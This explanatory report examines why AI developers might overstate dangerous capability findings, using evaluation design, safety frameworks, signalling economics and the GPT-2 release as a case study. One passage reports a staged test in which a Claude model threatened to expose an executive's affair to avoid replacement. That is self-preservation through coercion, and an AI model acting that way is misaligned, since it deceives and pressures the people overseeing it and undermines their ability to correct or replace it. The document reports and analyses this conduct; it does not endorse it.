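# Incentives for AI developers to overstate dangerous capability findings

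## What a dangerous capability finding is, and who gains from one

A dangerous capability finding is a conclusion, based on tests, that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can, or may be able to, do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems, helping people make biological or chemical weapons, or speeding up AI research. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run many of these tests on their own models and publish the results. A danger claim is a company's public statement that its model has, or may have, such an ability.

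Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that AI companies have been the main source of details about the technology and its risks, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. So it matters whether a company's account matches its evidence. A company overstates a danger when it claims more than the evidence available at the time supports, and understates it when it claims less than that evidence supports or says nothing about it.

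### How developers test for danger

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computers. Its testers set up twenty servers, give the model the tools a human attacker would use, and tell it to break in. The model gets into fourteen. This is a simple dangerous capability evaluation, and the score means very little unless you know how the testers set up the test.

If the target servers ran old software with publicly known flaws, and nobody was watching for intruders, fourteen out of twenty is evidence about neglected servers. Announcing on that basis that the model can break into banks would overstate the finding. Researchers call the match between a test and the ability they want to measure construct validity. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, a study of how exaggerated claims about AI arise, traces part of the problem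 to tests that lack it: developers do well on an artificial set of questions and then describe the score as general reasoning.

How much danger a model adds can depend heavily on the baseline it is compared with. If a free scanning program gets into thirteen of the same twenty servers, the model has added one. For weapons, likewise, the danger lies in how much better a person does with the model than with a search engine and a textbook. Anthropic's baseline for one of its biological weapons thresholds is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A developer that compared its new model with last year's would find a smaller increase from the same experiment.

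Elicitation, the effort spent on getting a model to show its full ability, can bias a test result in either direction. Too little of it hides dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026) recorded in the published log of its safety policy that some of its tests up to October 2024 lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers sample many answers and keep the best one. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

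Heavy elicitation also makes it harder to report results fairly. A model that succeeds at a given break-in on 5% of attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in fifty independent attempts. The higher figure matters if an attacker can keep retrying unnoticed, while the lower one matters if the first failure sets off an alarm. A company that reports only that the model "broke in" presents a best case as typical.

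### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

Developers compare such results with a safety framework, a published policy on which safeguards apply once a model reaches stated levels of danger, called capability thresholds. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December. Both were voluntary, but they have since gained some legal weight. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

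OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones. Under the current *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

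OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out a demanding definition of Critical for hacking. A model qualifies if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (ways to use software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) across many well-defended critical systems, with no human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The case of the fourteen neglected servers would not be evidence of either ability.

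How OpenAI should test for this is much less settled. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the document contains almost nothing about the tests themselves and that OpenAI had yet to work out its response to Critical models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework. In late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

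Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds and pairs each with steps that the company plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. It took effect on July 8, 2026.

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Maintain or improve existing protections, including filters on dangerous exchanges, constant searches for ways around them, and security controls |
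| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to design a new weapon | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Describe the models' abilities, their tendencies and the company's monitoring in regular Risk Reports |
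| Automated research and development | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, assess the models' alignment, and submit reports on this to outside review |

Anthropic accompanies each plan with a stricter recommendation for the whole industry, which is that developers should make a strong argument that the harm in question will not happen. It does not promise to follow these recommendations alone, because it argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic now promises to delay only in narrower cases, such as when it has a highly capable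 model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Saying that its model has crossed a threshold therefore commits the company to less in 2026 than it would have in 2023.

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the managers who make the final judgment on whether a model is dangerous are also responsible for the company's income. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

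### From the threshold to the headline

A comparison with a threshold can end in yes, no, or "we cannot rule it out". The last is a common source of overstatement because readers take it as a weaker yes. It depends on the tests as much as on the model, because a developer that tests hastily can rule out less. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. OpenAI wrote on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had shown the model to meet the threshold. Readers who had taken the August statement as a yes turned out to be right, but the statement had not established that.

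Thresholds that depend on forecasts leave still more room for judgment. Anthropic's test for "double the rate of progress" compounds yearly gains. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects this, provided that automation is a plausible cause of much of it.

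Under that wording, Anthropic gave different answers on consecutive days in November 2026, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document reporting the model's tests and safeguards) that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. On November 10, it told prospective shareholders that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner observes that both statements can be true. A reader who saw only the prospectus could easily conclude that the model on sale was the dangerous one.

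Outside reviewers also disagreed about how to read the evidence. Anthropic's public risk report in August had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from its figures, and thought the public text understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took METR's later and broader study to imply that Anthropic had already crossed it; she works at METR but had no part in the study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other readers are poorly placed to choose between these views.

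Qualifications start to drop out in the press statement that follows the system card, even if nobody lies. In the example of the twenty servers, the card would give the age of the software and the number of attempts. The company's announcement might keep only "the model can compromise servers without human help", and a newspaper might print "New AI can hack into anything". Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report on METR's study is a mild case of this. METR, which had no model to sell, had estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani opened with the statement that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly, and restored the qualification further down. Thais points out that many journalists lack the background to judge technical claims even when researchers describe them precisely,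 and that researchers often use vaguer words like "superhuman".

### What a company can gain by looking dangerous

Most people who worry about companies testing their own models worry that the companies will understate the danger. A finding that a model is dangerous can delay its release, oblige the company to pay for safeguards and give regulators a reason to step in. The same company designs the test and decides what to publish.

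But developers also have a conflict of interest in the other direction. Thais describes a "novelty trap", a term she takes from earlier work on technology, in which pressure for quick returns leads developers to exaggerate how inventive their work is and play down doubts about safety. These two habits conflict when a capability is dangerous, because the same ability is both the achievement and the danger. For example, a model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software is also an impressive programmer.

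A claim that a model is dangerous also advertises the model's power to customers and investors. Because the claim sounds like an admission, they may be less suspicious of it than of a boast. Critics have accused developers of using danger claims as advertising, from OpenAI with GPT-2 in 2019 to Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

Danger claims also support regulation, which can burden a developer's rivals. Legal duties to test, document and secure models cost money, and they add less cost for a large company that already does these things voluntarily than for a newcomer. Economists use the term regulatory capture when rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Developers do combine warnings of danger with arguments for rules. For example, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out the risks of AI alongside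 proposed principles for legislation. Someone who believed the warnings would also write this. Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, which fits poorly with a plan to burden them through regulation.

The remaining gain is that a dangerous capability finding gives a developer a reason to keep its model closed. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without its maker. If a model is dangerous, withholding its weights or restricting who may use it looks responsible, and it also protects the maker's investment from imitators. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a reason that could reflect concern about a race between developers, a wish to stay ahead of competitors, or both. Larger restrictions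 may cost the developer more sales. For example, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

### Whether a claim is true and whether it is sincere

A company can gain in any of these ways from a true warning, so the gain doesn't show that the warning is false, though people who notice it often draw that conclusion. Whether the model has the ability is a separate question from why the company issued the warning. The warning is sincere precaution if the company would have issued the same one with nothing to gain, and strategic alarm if the company made, timed or worded it for the gain. Either kind of warning can be true or false, which gives four combinations.

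| | Sincere precaution | Strategic alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | The model can break into well-defended systems, and the company would have warned the public in any case | The model can break into well-defended systems, and the company holds the news until the week lawmakers vote on a bill it favors |
| **The claim is false** | The testers used easy targets without realizing it, believed the result and raised the alarm | The company knew that the targets were easy and raised the alarm for the publicity |

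People tend to forget that some true claims are made for gain and some false ones in good faith. A regulator who dismissed a true claim because of its timing would leave real systems undefended. Treating an honest mistake as fraud would teach testers to keep quiet until they were certain, which may not be until late, since even METR and Anthropic find the thresholds hard to judge.

Motives are also usually mixed. A company may sincerely believe that its model is dangerous and still word the warning to serve its marketing. Repeating the test on harder targets, with a proper baseline, can show whether the model has the ability, but not what the company believed when it made the claim. That has to be judged from what the company knew at the time and what it was willing to give up.

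## When a danger claim carries information: a simple economic model

When a company announces that its model is dangerous, outsiders have to judge the claim from the announcement, any accompanying evidence, and what the company does next. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly in markets where sellers know more than buyers. How much a buyer can learn from a seller's claims depends on whether false claims hurt the seller and whether the buyer can check them.

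### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if it carries no extra penalty for the speaker when it is false. "Our new model is frighteningly good at hacking" comes close if the company offers no evidence and sells the model as usual. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on the sender's message, when their interests differ somewhat. They showed that the sender will, at best, divide the possibilities into ranges and report which range contains the truth, rather than report exactly what it knows.

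Suppose an AI model's danger lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants to take as much precaution as the danger warrants, while the company wants the public to react as if the danger were 0.1 higher. If the company reported exact figures and the public took them at face value, the company would add 0.1 to each. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would add more, and the figures would end up carrying no information about the danger.

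A report of just "low" or "high" can be credible if the line between them is at 0.3. The public assumes the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A company whose model is at exactly 0.3 would like a reaction of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Companies on either side of the line prefer to report their true category. If the company wants the public to overreact by only 0.05, a report with three categories can be credible. If it wants an overreaction of 0.25 or more, no division into categories is credible, and the public should ignore the announcement.

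A bare danger claim can carry some information, but it carries less the more the company gains from alarm. A precise figure that nobody can check deserves no more trust than the word "high". Cheap talk can still be useful, and Farrell and Rabin, two economists who surveyed the subject, suspect that people share most information without costly signals. For example, a company that wants its customers to install a security patch has good reason to describe the threat accurately.

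Most danger claims carry some risk for the company making them, because an employee might object or a journalist might find the test results. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers this middle case. In the model, almost every sender exaggerates and receivers discount the claims accordingly, but the senders at the top of the scale make the same extreme claims. By that logic, readers learn little from the word "unprecedented" once every company with a strong model uses it.

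### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can identify productive workers before hiring them. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and an unproductive one 1. A unit of education costs the unproductive worker 1 in money and effort, and the productive worker 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units raises a worker's wage by 1, but costs the unproductive worker 1.5 and the productive worker 0.75. Only productive workers get the education, so the employer can rely on a diploma even if the courses taught nothing useful.

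A signal has to cost more for people who are faking it. If education cost everyone 0.75, everyone would enroll and employers would learn nothing from a diploma. *Undermining Mental Proof*, a 2024 paper on how AI affects trust, likewise holds that a signal works only if faking it has a real net cost, and notes that honest and dishonest senders may differ in their gains rather than their costs.

Keeping a model off the market for six months loses an AI company about the same sales whether or not the model is dangerous. But if it is dangerous, the company also avoids the blame for an attack. Suppose the delay costs 60, a reputation for having a powerful model is worth 40, and avoiding the attack is worth 50. A company with a dangerous model then gains 30 by delaying, while a bluffing company loses 20. Only the first will delay, so a delay is evidence that the model is dangerous. If the reputation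 were worth 70, the bluffing company would gain 10 and delay too, so a delay would no longer distinguish the two.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake however much the sender spends, and treats "fakeability" as a matter of degree. A signal that can be faked can still be informative if it is costly to send, as long as honest senders can afford it. A working exploit against a well-defended system is hard to fake because a weak model could not have produced it, although a human expert might have helped. A published set of ethical principles is much easier to fake, and the paper warns that such a document may be useless for predicting how the company will behave.

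### Evidence that outsiders can check

Two papers from 1981 consider sellers who can be vague or silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check what they say. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with a closed box of apples. If the seller says "there are at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst, sellers do best to disclose everything. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data about a product.

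A company that wants its model to look dangerous has a reason to report every alarming result. If it says that the model broke into "at least six" of twenty servers, readers should therefore assume six. If it could publish checkable evidence and doesn't, they should assume that the evidence is weak.

This reasoning often fails for danger claims, for several reasons:

- The claim may be too vague to check. Grossman's example is a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". "Too dangerous to release" has the same problem unless the company ties it to a particular test.
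- The company may have a good reason for silence. Publishing an unpatched software flaw helps attackers, so a company with strong evidence may keep as quiet as one with none.
- Readers may not know which way the company leans. If it wants to look dangerous, the results it leaves out are probably reassuring, but if it wants to look safe they are probably alarming.
- Readers may not know what is missing. Milgrom's proof requires the buyer to be able to tell when the salesman is holding something back, which he acknowledges is an extreme assumption.

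Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst of those. For example, if a model's scores on twenty tests are spread evenly at random between 0 and 100, its average will be around 50, but its best three scores will average about 90. Readers who see only those three scores in a press release cannot allow for this, because they don't know that there were twenty tests.

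Grossman suggests that a seller who cannot prove quality in advance offer a warranty that depends on something the buyer will see later, such as whether a car breaks down. A developer could similarly promise to publish the flaws its model found once their owners have fixed them.

### How far an alarm should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a warning weakens when developers raise alarms for strategic reasons. If 300 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, a given model has a 30% chance of being dangerous before any announcement.

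Sincere companies make some mistakes. Suppose they raise the alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If every company is sincere, there are 270 true alarms and 70 false ones, and an alarm lifts the probability that a model is dangerous to 270/340, or about 79%.

Now suppose that half the companies are strategic and raise the alarm for every model they make. Together, the two groups raise it for 95% of dangerous models and 55% of safe ones. The probability of danger after an alarm is then

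(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.55) ≈ 43%.

Alarms become less informative almost entirely because the number raised about safe models grows from 70 to 385. Even a few strategic companies make alarms somewhat less informative. If one in ten is strategic, an alarm raises the probability that a model is dangerous to only 67%.

But 43% is still more than 30%, so a reader who learns that half of all companies bluff should trust an alarm less but still think the model more likely to be dangerous than before the alarm.

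In this example, overstatement makes alarms less informative but doesn't affect silence. Only sincere companies stay silent, so a model without an alarm has about a 5% chance of being dangerous however many strategic companies there are. Understatement would make silence less informative. If half the companies always hid danger and the rest were sincere, a model with an alarm would still have a 79% chance of being dangerous, but the chance for a model without one would rise to 20%.

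### When a false alarm pays

A company that cares only about its own gain will raise a false alarm if

B > K + qL.

B is what the company gains if people believe the claim. K is the cost of the restrictions that go with the claim, such as lost sales. The chance that someone exposes the claim as false is q, and L is what the company loses if that happens. The formula assumes that the company keeps B even after exposure, as it would keep money it had already raised from investors. If exposure wipes out the gain, L has to include the lost gain.

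Let B be 100, K be 10 and L be 200. If the chance of exposure is 0.2, a false alarm costs the developer 10 + 0.2 × 200 = 50 on average and leaves a profit of 50. If the chance is 0.6, the average cost is 130 and the developer loses 30. The developer breaks even when the chance of exposure is 0.45.

An honest company that restricts its model pays K just as a dishonest one does, but it has less to fear from qL, the expected loss from exposure, because its claim is true. Making restrictions more expensive therefore discourages honest warnings as well as false ones, whereas better outside testing, which raises q, mostly discourages false ones. Vague wording lowers q because a claim such as "we cannot rule out" is hard to expose as false, so a company can make it at little risk.

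B also depends on how many other companies are bluffing. When every company is sincere, an alarm shifts readers' beliefs by 49 percentage points. Suppose this shift is worth 100 to the company, and the value falls in proportion for smaller shifts. When half the companies are strategic, an alarm shifts beliefs by 13 points and is worth about 25, less than the 50 that a false alarm costs when q is 0.2. Once about a quarter of companies bluff, bluffing is no longer profitable, and even an honest company's alarm has lost half its effect.

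### "Decoding Intentions" and four ways to pay

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They define a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will incur a political, reputational or monetary cost if it backs down or fails to keep its word. They distinguish the same four kinds that Quek (2020) had derived, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, from when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what happens afterwards. The last column of the table applies these four kinds to danger claims.

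| Kind | When the sender pays | Examples in *Decoding Intentions* | A way to back a danger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models | Promise not to release the model until outside testers agree |
| Sunk costs | At once, with no way to recover the money | Large investments in testing facilities | Pay outside experts to repeat the tests |
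| Installment costs | Later, over a period | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of AI chips | Give up sales for as long as the restriction lasts |
| Reducible costs | At once, but later actions can offset the cost | Investments in more interpretable AI models | Build safeguards that later allow the company to sell the model |

Quek, who studies relations between states, also ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. Reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, while sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands did so only when the costs were high. If this carries over to AI companies, a bluffer could gain some credibility by spending a little and earning it back later.

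Quek points out that installment costs have a weakness too, because the sender may stop incurring them. A company that announces an indefinite restriction has incurred only the first day's cost. To make the rest credible, it may also need to tie its hands, for instance by stating publicly what would have to happen before it released the model.

*Decoding Intentions* has three case studies. The first is about military AI and autonomous weapons, where governments might misread one another and escalate by accident. The second is about the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", meaning AI that respects human rights and privacy. This signal had costs, perhaps unintended, because it could alienate partners who do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

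The brief's third case study compares OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card with its GPT-4 model in March 2023. Researchers found the card useful, but the brief judges it less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similar product. The brief counts the revenue Anthropic might have lost by waiting as an installment cost and concludes that the delay made the company's safety commitments more credible.

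Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar account in 2026. According to NDTV, he said that the company had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out in 2022 and held it back to avoid starting a race, giving up its lead in the market. But how informative a signal is depends on what the sender expected to lose at the time. Few people knew in mid-2022 how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic may have expected to lose less from the delay than it now appears to have lost.

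Helen Toner, one of the brief's authors, sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until late 2023 (Fortune, 2024), so she was criticizing a company that she helped to govern. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a report that the criticism led to a confrontation with Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who then allegedly tried to get her off the board.

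### Where the model is too simple

The Bayesian example treats companies as either sincere or strategic, but one company can be both. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team on the company's "blackmail exercise", a staged test in which a Claude model threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. The team member said the exercise was meant to produce results that would be "visceral enough to land with people" when described to policymakers. Anthropic made a strategic choice by designing the test for its effect on an audience. The same researcher may well believe that the risk is real and that vivid evidence is the only way to get people to pay attention to it.

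Companies can also deceive themselves. Testers who expect to find danger may stop checking once they have found it, and colleagues who share their expectations may not push back. Suppose that such companies raise the alarm for 90% of dangerous models, as before, but also for 40% of safe ones. An alarm from one of them then lifts the probability of danger to only 49%, even though nobody has lied. The prospect of exposure will not deter these companies, because they do not expect anyone to prove them wrong. They will also willingly bear the cost of restrictions. A costly signal can therefore show that a company believes its claim without showing that the claim is true.

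The economic model also assumes that restricting an AI model costs the company something. If the restriction is profitable, K is negative. With K at −40 and the other numbers as before, a false alarm pays even when the chance of exposure is 0.6, because the total cost is −40 + 120 = 80, which is less than the gain of 100. A company with a harmless AI model would then want to restrict it too, so the restriction would no longer show that the company was sincere.

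Critics made this argument about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in 2026 as too dangerous. A commentary reposted by Low (2026) says that telling people they can't have something because it is too strong is clever marketing, since "nothing sparks a stronger desire than withholding". It also says that Anthropic was right to take the model seriously. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with the cynics, noting that the company released Fable, a version of Mythos with safety guardrails, two months after the announcement. A short restriction loses few sales and can build demand for the eventual release, so K may well have been negative. An outsider would need to know how much Anthropic could have sold in those two months, and how much of the later demand came from the wait, to find out.

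## GPT-2's staged release in 2019

Critics have accused AI companies of withholding models for publicity since at least February 14, 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but did not release the full version. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in a text, using 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Given an opening sentence, the model could write a page of text by repeatedly adding a likely next word. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor.

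GPT-2's results were impressive but uneven. OpenAI reported in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that the model produced something reasonable in about half of its attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had hand-picked the published samples, though it thought them fairly representative.

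### The announcement and the headlines

OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine for such models: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. Because of these concerns, it wrote, "we are not releasing the trained model". It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data, training code and the full model's weights.

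OpenAI also called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the Guardian told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found GPT-2's writing astoundingly humanlike but still called one such headline overwrought. The headlines left out OpenAI's doubts about its own decision, and the Guardian's greatly exaggerated a worry about spam and fake news.

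OpenAI was partly responsible for this. According to The Next Web, it had emailed selected journalists in advance under embargo, so the stories all appeared on the same day. Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that OpenAI also let a few news outlets try a demonstration version. Some reporters could therefore experiment with the full model's output, while most researchers who might have put it in context could not.

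Over the next nine months OpenAI released the rest of the model in stages.

| Month in 2019 | Version released (parameters) | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Larger versions write more coherent text and are easier to misuse |
| May | 355 million | The risk is substantially lower than for the full model, and many others could already train one this good |
| August | 774 million | People have found many good uses for the smaller versions, and there is minimal evidence of misuse |
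| November | 1.5 billion | The text is only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and there is still no strong evidence of misuse |

From May, OpenAI also shared the unreleased versions with outside partners. Four research institutions studied how convincing the models' text was, how extremists might use it, what biases it contained and how easily software could detect it.

### What the critics objected to

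A day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative, with many holding that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI's only reason to withhold it was to attract media attention. The AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the danger claim as clickbait, according to Lipton (2019), in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Lipton, also a machine learning researcher, found it plausible that GPT-2's fake articles had worried OpenAI's staff, but he thought the company had a history of winning attention for immature work by playing up its safety aspects.

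Others suspected a commercial motive. Synced (2019) reported that when OpenAI set up a for-profit division, the software engineer Brian Baliat said he could now see why it had not released the full model. OpenAI released that model for free in November, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to sell it. The free release does not rebut the charge of publicity-seeking, since OpenAI had already received the press coverage.

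Withholding the model also made the research harder to check. A team at Brown University that tried to rebuild GPT-2 could not find out exactly how OpenAI had filtered its training data, and got no answers after several attempts to contact the original researchers. AI researchers normally shared their trained models, and Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, recalls that many saw the decision as an offensive departure from academic norms, especially for a company with "open" in its name. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, co-wrote the announcement, as did Dario Amodei.

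OpenAI had also not stated a threat model, which would explain who would misuse GPT-2, with what skills and money, and how much the model would help them. It had only listed four possible malicious uses. Clark now concedes this point. He writes that OpenAI had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had no experiment to support its claim about impersonation, which made its reasoning harder to trust.

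The last objection was that others could build the same thing. Lipton called GPT-2 a step that any of dozens of equally strong labs might have taken within a month or two, and asked what OpenAI achieved by withholding it.

### Two students rebuild the model

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month the Brown team published its version, trained by two master's students who had never worked on language models. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that they collected web pages through Reddit links, as OpenAI had, and adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study fake news. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard datasets. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided.

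The students argued that if they could do this, a great many other people could too, so OpenAI's delay protected nobody. They also thought releasing the model would help defenders, because large language models were then the best tools for detecting text written by other language models.

Their success shows that the barrier was low for people with university backing, donated computing power and published code to start from, though it was higher for others. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of the same size alone, but it performed significantly worse than GPT-2. Leahy explained in his *Addendum* that he had decided not to release it, partly because even a weak copy might help someone build a better one.

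Lipton's "month or two" was also too short. About six months passed before anyone published a full-sized equivalent, partly because several groups followed OpenAI's example. Grover's developers released their model in stages, and the AI company Hugging Face withheld its own large version. The delay OpenAI gained therefore depended on other groups' cooperation.

### The defense: trying out a norm early

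OpenAI had never claimed that it could keep the technology from spreading. In February it said that biotechnology and cybersecurity researchers had long debated how to publish work that others might misuse, and that AI researchers would eventually need to do the same. It hoped its decision would give them a case to discuss and time to do so. If the aim was to practice handling such decisions, the model didn't have to be very dangerous.

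The argument had supporters outside OpenAI. The magazine The Gradient published an appeal to OpenAI to release the model, and then a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which disputed the common belief that wider access to AI is always good.

OpenAI's conduct in the autumn fits this account. By November, other organizations had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 no longer prevented much. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

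OpenAI gave concern about misuse as the reason for its February decision, rather than presenting it simply as a drill, and journalists reported it as a warning. When a reader defended the decision as a drill, Lipton answered that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion about malicious uses.

### What the follow-up study found

OpenAI and its partners published their evidence in August and updated it in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) supplied much of what the announcement had lacked, including a rough threat model with three kinds of attacker: unskilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers who might build spam tools, and well-funded groups such as those backed by states.

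In an early experiment by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles from the model's output, as a propagandist might.

Kreps and McCain then ran a test without the human editor. Each version of the model continued the first sentence of a news story about a North Korean ship, and 200 people per version rated the results for believability, accuracy and clarity. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited it as a reason to release the full model. Some readers noticed absurdities, such as two past nuclear wars between the United States and North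 Korea, and several suspected fake news, but none of them said they thought a machine had written the story.

These experiments show that GPT-2 could produce passable fake news, but not how much it added to what a propagandist could already write by hand. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it was still unclear how to compare two models' potential for misuse.

OpenAI's best detector correctly classified about 95% of long passages as human- or machine-written, where guessing would get 50%. Shorter passages were harder to classify. A simpler detector did much worse when the model chose freely among all possible next words, with accuracy falling from 88% on text from the smallest version of GPT-2 to 74% on text from the largest.

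Even 95% accuracy is too low for a website to rely on. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is wrong about 5% of each kind. It catches 95 of the machine-written posts but also flags 495 posts by people, so about five of every six flags are wrong. OpenAI estimated that a usable system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring public forums where people had organized disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse and a few explicit plans, but no actual misuse. Those involved seemed to know little about the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have briefly created some of the interest in misuse.

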